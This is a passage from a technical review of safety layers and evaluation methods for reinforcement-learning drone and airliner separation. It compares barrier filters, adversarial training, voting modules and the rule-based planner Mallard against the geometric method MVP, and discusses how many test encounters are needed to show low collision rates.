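Newer command filters handle position errors much better, at least around fixed obstacles. In *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, Rober, Jia and How (2026) simulated a small drone flying past an obstacle 25 centimetres in radius, with position errors of up to 30 centimetres. An ordinary barrier filter failed in 17.7% of 1,000 runs.

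A filter that required each command to be safe for every possible position prevented all failures, but 2% of the drones did not reach the goal in time. If the drone may be on either side of the obstacle's centre, no single turn suits both cases, so the filter can delay the drone's turn. Rober and colleagues split the barrier condition into the change in the safety margin that occurs regardless of the command and the change the command causes. They use the worst case for the first part and the estimated position for the second. This filter had no failures or late arrivals, and the average flight took 4.58 seconds instead of 4.50. After each calculation, a further check can show whether the safety guarantee holds at that step.

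They also trained a network to replace the worst-case calculation. It was faster and also had no failures, but it lost the guarantee. On a four-legged robot with drifting position estimates, it prevented collisions in all ten trials, compared with seven of ten for the ordinary filter. These tests show that Zongo and Wei's result doesn't hold for all command filters, but none of them involved moving traffic, so they don't show that the method would work for separation.

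A method between correcting inputs and correcting commands uses the policy's own value estimates. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lütjens, Everett and How (2019) calculate the lowest value the network could give each command in any situation that fits the observation, and the system picks the command whose lowest value is highest. It therefore judges each command by its own worst case, whereas input correction uses one estimate of the traffic for all commands.

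In simulations of a robot avoiding a pedestrian, this reduced collisions when the position data were noisy or falsified. When the assumed error was too large, the robot moved away from the pedestrian and never reached its goal, much as too high an assumed level harmed the drones' performance. The calculation gives a proven lower limit on the network's estimates, but the estimates may be wrong. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) also plans for the worst possible state, but uses past observations to rule out some of the possible states. This could help drones, since a drone's successive positions have to fit the speeds it can fly.

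### Why only the command filter can carry a certificate

Input correction relies on the policy to react well to the corrected data. Zongo and Wei acknowledge that it therefore offers no safety guarantee of its own, while a barrier filter can give one that holds for any policy. An authority that requires proof might prefer the barrier filter even if it performs worse in simulation. However, drones using the filter that Zongo and Wei tested had about as many near mid-air collisions as drones without it.

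Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) set out three requirements for such a guarantee in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*. The filter must produce a set of allowed commands that contains no unsafe ones, the policy must have no way to bypass the filter, and a tested fallback must be ready when the policy chooses a command outside the set. An operator can then replace the policy without repeating the safety argument.

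Testing commands one at a time is not enough if the test can make mistakes. Suppose the test wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe commands, and the policy keeps proposing commands until one passes. If the first ten proposals are all unsafe and the test's errors are independent, it will accept one of them about 40% of the time.

The risk also adds up over a flight. A drone flying a 10-kilometre route at 20 metres per second makes 500 decisions, one per second. If the chance of an unsafe command in the allowed set is at most 1 in 100,000 at each decision, the risk over the whole flight is at most 0.5%, plus the risk that the fallback fails.

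Position errors set a harder limit. Suppose a drone flies between two others on the same route and has to slow down if it is too close to the one in front, or speed up if it is too close to the one behind. Wan and colleagues prove that if the data look identical in both cases, a filter that lets an unsafe command through at most 1% of the time can offer a useful command at most 1% of the time. Better data can remove this limit, but changing the filter's formula can't. A policy with corrected inputs faces the same ambiguity because it has to choose one command for both cases.

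### Voting over altered inputs

An earlier safety module also changed the policy's inputs, but it used random changes instead of worst-case ones. In *Safety Enhancement for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Separation Assurance*, Guo, Brittain and Wei (2021) trained a policy in one simple sector to adjust the speeds of airliners. They then tested it without retraining in three more complex sectors, counting the aircraft that got through without coming within 3 nautical miles of another.

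One part of the module makes five copies of the observation and adds random noise of up to a tenth of the range to each input. The policy gives a command for each copy, and the aircraft flies the most common one. The other part uses dropout, which switches off each unit of the network with a probability of 20%. It runs the network five times and picks a command at random in proportion to how often each came up. If the five runs give different commands, the network's output is probably unreliable, often because its training included little similar traffic.

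| Sector | Policy alone | Noisy copies | Dropout | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 24.60 | 28.60 | 27.21 | 27.60 |
| C | 25.69 | 29.93 | 30.00 | 29.81 |
| D | 23.48 | 25.40 | 26.20 | 25.05 |

Each part helped in every sector, but combining them never beat using the better one alone, and in sectors C and D it did worse than either. In heavier traffic, the combination improved the result in sector C by much more, from 18.80 to 29.20. Sector B also appeared in the 2020 study by Brittain and colleagues, where policies trained in the sectors they flew got nearly all 30 aircraft through. Retraining therefore probably works better than the module when the sector is known in advance.

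The test covered unfamiliar sectors with accurate position data, so it doesn't show how the module would handle faulty navigation. A majority vote is also a poor defence against rare dangers. If four copies lead to "hold speed" and one leads to "slow down" because the other aircraft may be very close, the aircraft holds its speed, whereas input correction would act on the dangerous possibility.

### Training with false positions

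A designer can also prepare the policy for navigation errors before it flies. Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation*, trained a policy for the same kind of drone traffic in two stages. They first trained it with accurate data and kept a frozen copy. In the second stage, the program sometimes replaced the true observation with a false one:

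false input = true input − largest error × sign of the critic's slope

The sign of the slope shows whether the critic's value rises or falls as that input increases. The formula uses these signs to shift every input by its largest possible error in the direction that lowers the value, which takes a single calculation.

Two extra penalties kept training stable. One discouraged the policy from reacting differently to true and false observations, and the other kept it close to the frozen copy when the data were accurate. With only the first penalty, the drones had many near mid-air collisions even when the data were accurate.

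In 100 runs per setting, the ordinary policy had almost no near mid-air collisions until about 25% of observations were false, and about 18 per run at 95%. The retrained policy had almost none until about 35%, and about 5 per run at 95%. These percentages are not comparable with the severity levels in the input-correction study. At 35% here, about a third of the observations are wrong by up to 60 metres and the rest are exact, whereas at a severity of 0.35 in that study, every observation may be wrong by up to 21 metres.

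The attacks also differ. The critic gives low values to dangerous traffic, so the formula tends to make traffic look more dangerous than it is, while the attacker in the other study hides danger. The results therefore don't show how the retrained policy would cope with hidden danger. Zongo and colleagues also expect the policy's advantage to shrink against a persistent attacker who slowly and smoothly shifts a drone's reported position away from its true one. They compared the retrained policy only with the ordinary one, so adding random noise during training might work just as well.

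The paper proves a limit on how much reward the policy can lose to false observations, but this gives little assurance of safety. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99 and 35% false observations, the limit is lower than the largest possible loss only if the policy reacts almost identically to true and false data. The limit also applies to total reward, not to near mid-air collisions.

Zongo and Wei expect adversarial training and input correction to complement each other but have not tested them together. The two could also work against each other, because input correction relies on the policy reacting more cautiously when traffic looks closer, while the second stage of training penalises the policy for changing its command when the false data make traffic look more dangerous.

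## Testing what the learned policy still contributes

A good safety layer can make a poor policy look good. If the layer corrects every dangerous command, the aircraft may stay apart whether the commands come from a trained network or from one line of code. The network is much harder to certify than the layer, so a designer needs to know whether the network still adds anything once the layer is on.

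### Five systems in the same traffic

The test runs five systems through the same simulated scenarios, with the same routes, take-off times, winds and position errors:

- MVP or another geometric method alone;
- the policy alone;
- the policy with its safety layer;
- a plain command to fly the planned route at the planned speed, with the same safety layer;
- a planner that does not learn, also with the same safety layer.

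Comparing the policy alone with MVP shows whether training found a better way to separate aircraft than MVP's formula. Comparing the policy with and without its safety layer shows how much of the safety comes from the layer. Neither comparison shows how much the policy contributes to the complete system.

Comparing the protected policy with a plain route command behind the same safety layer shows what the policy contributes. The route command ignores other traffic, so the layer does all the avoiding in that run, and any improvement over it comes from the policy. In the air taxi tests of Low and colleagues, a pairwise filter raised the number of runs without a violation from 19 to 90 out of 100 when each air taxi followed its fastest route. Without that baseline, 90 such runs from a learned policy behind the same filter would have looked like a success for learning.

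Comparing the policy with the planner tests whether the benefit requires learning. A policy may reduce losses of separation because it acts early, but a scheduler, a spacing rule or a search through possible manoeuvres can also act early. Low and colleagues' spacing rule raised the number of safe runs from 90 to 95.

The plain version depends on the design. If a network sets MVP's look-ahead time, the plain version uses a fixed look-ahead time, so it is MVP alone. If MVP is the fallback, the plain version keeps flying straight until the monitor hands control to MVP, so it is MVP started late. With an action mask, the plain version picks the allowed action closest to the route.

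The designer should also tune the simpler systems as carefully as the policy, choosing MVP's look-ahead time and the planner's settings on the scenarios used to train the network. All five systems should then be tested on new scenarios. Policies trained the same way but with different random seeds can behave differently, so the test should include several trained copies.

### An example with invented numbers

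Suppose a designer simulates each system on 10,000 drone flights at the training density and another 10,000 at 1.5 times that density. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| System | Losses of separation, training density | Average delay, training density | Override rate, training density | Losses of separation, 1.5 times training density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVP alone | 40 | 6 s | none | 100 |
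| Policy alone | 90 | 9 s | none | 520 |
| Policy with filter | 12 | 12 s | 3% | 130 |
| Plain route with filter | 14 | 15 s | 8% | 90 |
| Planner with filter | 11 | 11 s | 2% | 60 |

At this density, the filter accounts for nearly all of the separation. The plain route with the same filter has 14 losses, which differs from the filtered policy's count by only 2, and two counts of this size differ by about 5 through chance alone. Without this comparison, the designer would know only that the filtered policy had 87% fewer losses than the unfiltered policy and 70% fewer than MVP, the standard geometric method. Those results don't separate the policy's contribution from the filter's.

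The policy saves 3 seconds of delay per flight and needs fewer overrides than the plain route, but the planner does slightly better on both measures.

In the heavier traffic, the filtered policy has 130 losses and the plain route has 90. Chance would explain a gap of only about 15, so here the policy makes the system worse, probably because it leads aircraft into situations that the filter can't resolve. The filtered policy also does worse than MVP alone. Tests at the training density alone would not have shown this.

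A different result would justify the network. If, at the training density, the plain route with the filter had 60 losses of separation, the planner 40 and the filtered policy 12, the policy would be preventing losses that neither simpler system could.

### What to report

Losses of separation should be reported in a unit that an operator can use, such as events per flight. Zongo and Wei report 0.02 near mid-air collisions per run for their unfiltered policy with perfect navigation. Each run has about 65 drones, so this is about one event per 3,250 flights, or three a day for an operator with 10,000 daily flights. The average and worst-case severity should be reported too.

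The override rate needs to be given as both the share of time steps and the share of conflicts in which the safety layer acted. A low rate doesn't prove that the policy is good, because the layer may be missing dangerous commands.

Infeasible cases are decisions where no command passes the safety layer's check. A report should state how many occurred and how many led to a loss of separation.

Average delay and extra distance should include every flight, even those that never arrive. If the simulator deletes very late aircraft, they drop out of the average, and the system that delayed them looks faster. It is also better to compare systems at the same take-off rate than with the same number of aircraft in the air, because a system that delays flights keeps more aircraft airborne and makes its traffic denser. A test with a fixed number of aircraft hides this effect.

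Evaluations should report all these measures at several traffic densities, including some above the training density. Some networks accept only a fixed number of aircraft, so they cannot be tested with even one more.

### How many encounters a test needs

Suppose each encounter has a probability p of ending in a loss of separation, and the encounters are independent. The probability of seeing no loss in n encounters is

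(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If a test of n independent encounters has no losses of separation, the designer can say with 95% confidence that the loss rate per encounter is below about 3/n, because at that rate the chance of seeing no losses is about 5%. Showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 with the same confidence takes about 300,000 encounters without a loss.

If losses do occur, the test has to be longer:

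| Losses of separation in the test | Upper limit on the rate, 95% confidence | Encounters needed to show a rate below 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 / n | 474,000 |
| 2 | 6.3 / n | 630,000 |
| 3 | 7.8 / n | 775,000 |

A system has to be much safer than the limit to pass reliably. The chance of getting through 300,000 encounters without a loss is only 5% for a system whose true rate is 1 in 100,000, and 74% for one that is ten times safer.

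Comparing two good systems takes a similar number of flights. In the invented example, the filtered policy had 12 losses and the plain route had 14. If those were the true rates per 10,000 flights, each system would need about 260,000 flights for the gap to reach twice its standard error.

Encounters within one simulated run are not independent, because the aircraft share the same traffic and one aircraft's turn can cause another's conflict. The cautious approach is to count runs rather than encounters. Choi and colleagues tested each air taxi policy in 25 runs. Even if none of them had a loss, the result would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 11% of runs.

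The failure rate per encounter also differs from the failure rate per flight. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction*, a study from Boeing and the University of Illinois, tested a policy in more than 10,000 random encounters with one other aircraft and reports that it avoided the other aircraft and returned to its route in 98% of them. With that sample, the 2% failure rate is accurate to about 0.3 percentage points, which is precise enough to show that the policy can't be trusted alone. But if only one flight in 1,000 had such an encounter, the policy would fail on about 1 flight in 50,000. Converting one rate into the other requires data on how often real flights have such encounters.

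In most of the failures, the other aircraft started so close that the conflict was probably inevitable. Running MVP from the same starting positions would test this, since cases where MVP also fails may have no solution. The study did not run this baseline.

Its system also flew on a single-engine Cessna Caravan in Washington State in 2021. Such a flight test can show whether the aircraft follows the planned avoidance route, but it involves far too few encounters to measure a failure rate. The study leaves the flight data to a separate publication.

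### Learned policies against MVP

The most direct test of a policy against MVP is in *Distributed Conflict Resolution at High Traffic Densities with Reinforcement Learning* (Ribeiro, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra, 2022), from the Delft group that also developed the network that sets MVP's parameters. In this test, a network had full responsibility for separation. The drones flew at the same three traffic densities as in the hybrid study, with 50-metre protected zones. Every second, the policy could turn a drone by up to 15 degrees and change its speed by up to 5 metres per second. A second version could also make the drone climb or descend. The only penalty was 1 point for each loss of separation anywhere in the airspace.

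The policy was trained at the medium density. In new scenarios at half that density, the version without altitude changes had fewer and less severe losses of separation than MVP. At the medium density, the two were about equal, and at one and a half times that density, the policy had more losses than MVP. Each density had only three test scenarios, although each scenario contained hundreds of drones or more.

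Ribeiro and colleagues examined the policy's commands and found that it turned away from nearby drones even when there was no conflict. It also turned strongly for distant drones approaching head-on, and often slowed down to gain time. This caution is useful in light traffic, because a neighbour that suddenly turns can create a conflict with little time to resolve it, and head-on conflicts need sharp turns if the drone reacts late.

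Ribeiro and colleagues describe this as defending in advance. In their tests, MVP looked for conflicts up to 300 seconds ahead, so it should already have found any head-on conflict with a drone the policy could observe. The policy's advantage in those cases may therefore come from turning more strongly rather than noticing the conflict sooner.

In heavy traffic, the same caution is a drawback, because a drone that avoids every neighbour takes up more airspace and may find no command that fully resolves any of its conflicts. The policy also observed only the four nearest drones, so it had no information on some of the intruders in crowded conflicts. And it had learned to turn almost always in the same direction, right in one version and left in the other, which coordinates two drones well but is a crude rule for five.

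When altitude changes were allowed, the policy spread the drones over about three layers and had fewer conflicts and shorter routes than MVP, though its flights took slightly longer. As in the hybrid study, all the traffic started at one altitude, so the drones had empty airspace above and below.

Ribeiro and colleagues suggest turning the policy's behaviour into rules for geometric methods, such as a longer look-ahead time for head-on conflicts and some avoidance of close neighbours that are not yet in conflict. They didn't test these rules, and they warn that the rules may work only at low densities. MVP with both rules added would make a good non-learned planner for the five-way test. If it matched the policy in light traffic, the network would have been useful for designing the rules but would not need to run on the aircraft.

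Vlaskin, Groot and colleagues (2026, *Centralized Landing Flow Merging for Drones Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*) trained one ground-based network to steer ten drones towards a shared point on their final approach. They compared it with drones that separated themselves using MVP, and with drones that flew straight to the point without avoiding one another.

The network trained with protected zones of 278 metres, and the test used zones half that size. Over 10,000 simulated runs with ten drones each, the learned system finished 25% sooner than MVP but had slightly more intrusions, which Vlaskin and colleagues report as 0.015%. They conclude that MVP is still marginally safer, but they don't explain what the 0.015% is a percentage of.

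The comparison was uneven. The network gave commands every 50 seconds, to allow for radio and computing delays, while MVP updated every 10 seconds. Two drones closing at 20 metres per second cover a kilometre between the network's commands, about seven times the radius of the zone in the test. Vlaskin and colleagues suspect that this long interval caused some of the intrusions. However, the network had complete data on all ten drones and controlled them together.

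The 25% time saving may also have little to do with better merging, because the learned system tended to speed the drones up while MVP tended to slow them down. The learned system's reward had no term for time, but it deducted points at every step for flying off the direct course, so finishing sooner reduced the total deduction. A fairer test would also run MVP with a faster cruising speed.

The learning algorithm mattered more than the choice between learning and geometry. Soft actor-critic produced the successful policy, while proximal policy optimisation, with the same reward and standard settings, left the drones in a holding pattern. An operator can't assume that another team's good result will carry over to its own learned system.

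Vlaskin and colleagues also point to earlier work by their group in which learned methods seemed safer than geometric ones when sensor data were inaccurate. That would be a good reason to use a learned policy, so any comparison with MVP must include position errors.

### A planner that simulates before it acts

Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, argue that reinforcement learning is poorly suited to directing airliners. Their team includes researchers at the University of Exeter and NATS, the UK's main air traffic control provider. They object that controllers can't see why a network gave a command, which makes it hard to verify and trust. Networks that can choose any heading or speed also tend to make constant small changes, which suit neither pilots nor voice radio, although Kent and colleagues acknowledge that action-stacking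 reduces this problem. They add that training usually succeeds only in a simplified airspace, which leaves a gap between the simulator and real operations.

The objection about constant changes is weak for a drone that follows its own computer. The objection about simplification also applies to Mallard, the rule-based agent that Kent and colleagues propose as an alternative. Mallard works only where aircraft follow predefined satellite-guided routes, pilots comply with instructions and the weather is not severe. Most certification specialists share Kent and colleagues' concern about opaque networks. A safety layer only partly addresses that concern, because it can check a command but can't show why the network chose it.

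Mallard's routes have a parallel lane 3.5 nautical miles to each side, so the two outer lanes are 7 miles apart. Aircraft with the required navigation equipment stay within 1 mile of their lane, so two that pass each other in opposite outer lanes are at least 5 miles apart, the usual minimum separation.

Every few seconds, Mallard goes through the same steps:

1. It gives each aircraft the most efficient plan, as though there were no other traffic.
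2. It simulates the next hour for every aircraft in the sector and those due within 15 minutes. It repeats this with different winds, slow pilot responses and a 15-minute radio failure.
3. If two aircraft lose separation in any of these simulations, it takes the earliest such conflict and classifies it by the aircraft's relative headings, speeds and climbs or descents.
4. It applies the first manoeuvre on a ranked list for that type of conflict. For two aircraft meeting head-on at the same level, this is a move to parallel lanes. Later options include a descent, a climb or one aircraft trailing the other.
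5. It simulates the whole sector again. If a conflict remains, it resolves that one in the same way, and if it gets stuck, it undoes the last change and tries the next manoeuvre on the list.

Mallard accepts the first plan that is safe in all its simulations, even if a later one would cause less delay. Once it has moved an aircraft right, it can't move that aircraft back left until the conflict has passed. This rule prevents the switching between manoeuvres that Balachandran and colleagues warned about.

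The search stops after three changes in a row. With five manoeuvres per conflict, it simulates the sector at most 156 times, each time under several conditions. But four unrelated conflicts within the same hour could make the search fail, even if each were easy to resolve, unless Mallard had dealt with some of them in an earlier cycle. Kent and colleagues say they chose the limit of three changes during testing and could raise it. When the search fails, Mallard sends both aircraft to free altitudes and alerts a controller. Kent and colleagues rightly count this fallback as a failure in their tests.

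Simulating before acting doesn't give a guarantee either, because the simulated futures are samples. If a plan stays safe in 100 independent samples, its true risk could still be about 3%. Repeating the check every few seconds helps, since later simulations start from the aircraft's actual positions. But if the simulator models climb rates incorrectly, every check will have the same error.

The evidence for Mallard is preliminary. Controllers who went through example scenarios found its reasoning familiar, and it resolved conflicts in a few simple simulated cases without creating new ones. Kent and colleagues give no failure rates and do not compare it with a learned policy. Mallard is a strong candidate for the planner in the five-way test, at least for airliners on fixed routes, but nobody has shown that it would perform best.

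### Which comparisons researchers have run

The table shows which of the five systems appear in six studies of learned separation.

| Study | Geometric method alone | Policy alone | Policy with layer | Plain route with same layer | Non-learned planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ribeiro and colleagues, network that sets MVP's parameters | yes | no | yes | same as MVP alone | no |
| Ribeiro and colleagues, policy in full control | yes | yes | no | no | no |
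| Vlaskin and colleagues | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Zongo and Wei | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Choi and colleagues | no | no | yes | no | no |
| *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* | no | yes | no | no | no |

Ribeiro and colleagues tested two learned methods at the same traffic densities in separate studies. The policy in full control did worse than MVP above its training density, while the network that only set MVP's parameters did better. This suggests that the geometric part made the learned part more robust, though the two networks had different tasks and training lengths.

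The two studies that put a safety filter around a policy, one by Zongo and Wei and one by Choi and colleagues, did not test the filter without a learned policy. Choi and colleagues kept the same filter on in every version of their own system, so their tests can't show how much of the separation between aircraft comes from the policy.

Chen and colleagues came closer to the full test with their take-off scheduler. They ran the same scheduler with no in-flight avoidance, with a simple written rule and with the learned policy. The policy met the safety target in denser traffic than either of the others. This comparison shows that the policy contributed to safety, although the rule was weak and MVP was not tested.

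*GURU* (2026), which describes an AI system for engineering and operations work, also compares two approaches without a learned separation policy, in one simulated encounter between an aircraft and falling fragments. When the aircraft reacted only to DAIDALUS, it turned but still came too close to the fragments. When it first manoeuvred based on a forecast of where the fragments would go, with DAIDALUS monitoring the rest, it stayed clear. This is another case in which planning ahead helped, but a single constructed encounter is weak evidence.

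The missing runs would take little work. Zongo and Wei could replace their network's output with "hold speed" and run the same filter in the same traffic, with no new training. Choi and colleagues could do the same with a command to fly to the next waypoint at normal speed. MVP is available in BlueSky, the simulator that Zongo and Wei already use, so they would only need to choose a look-ahead time to run the geometric baseline.
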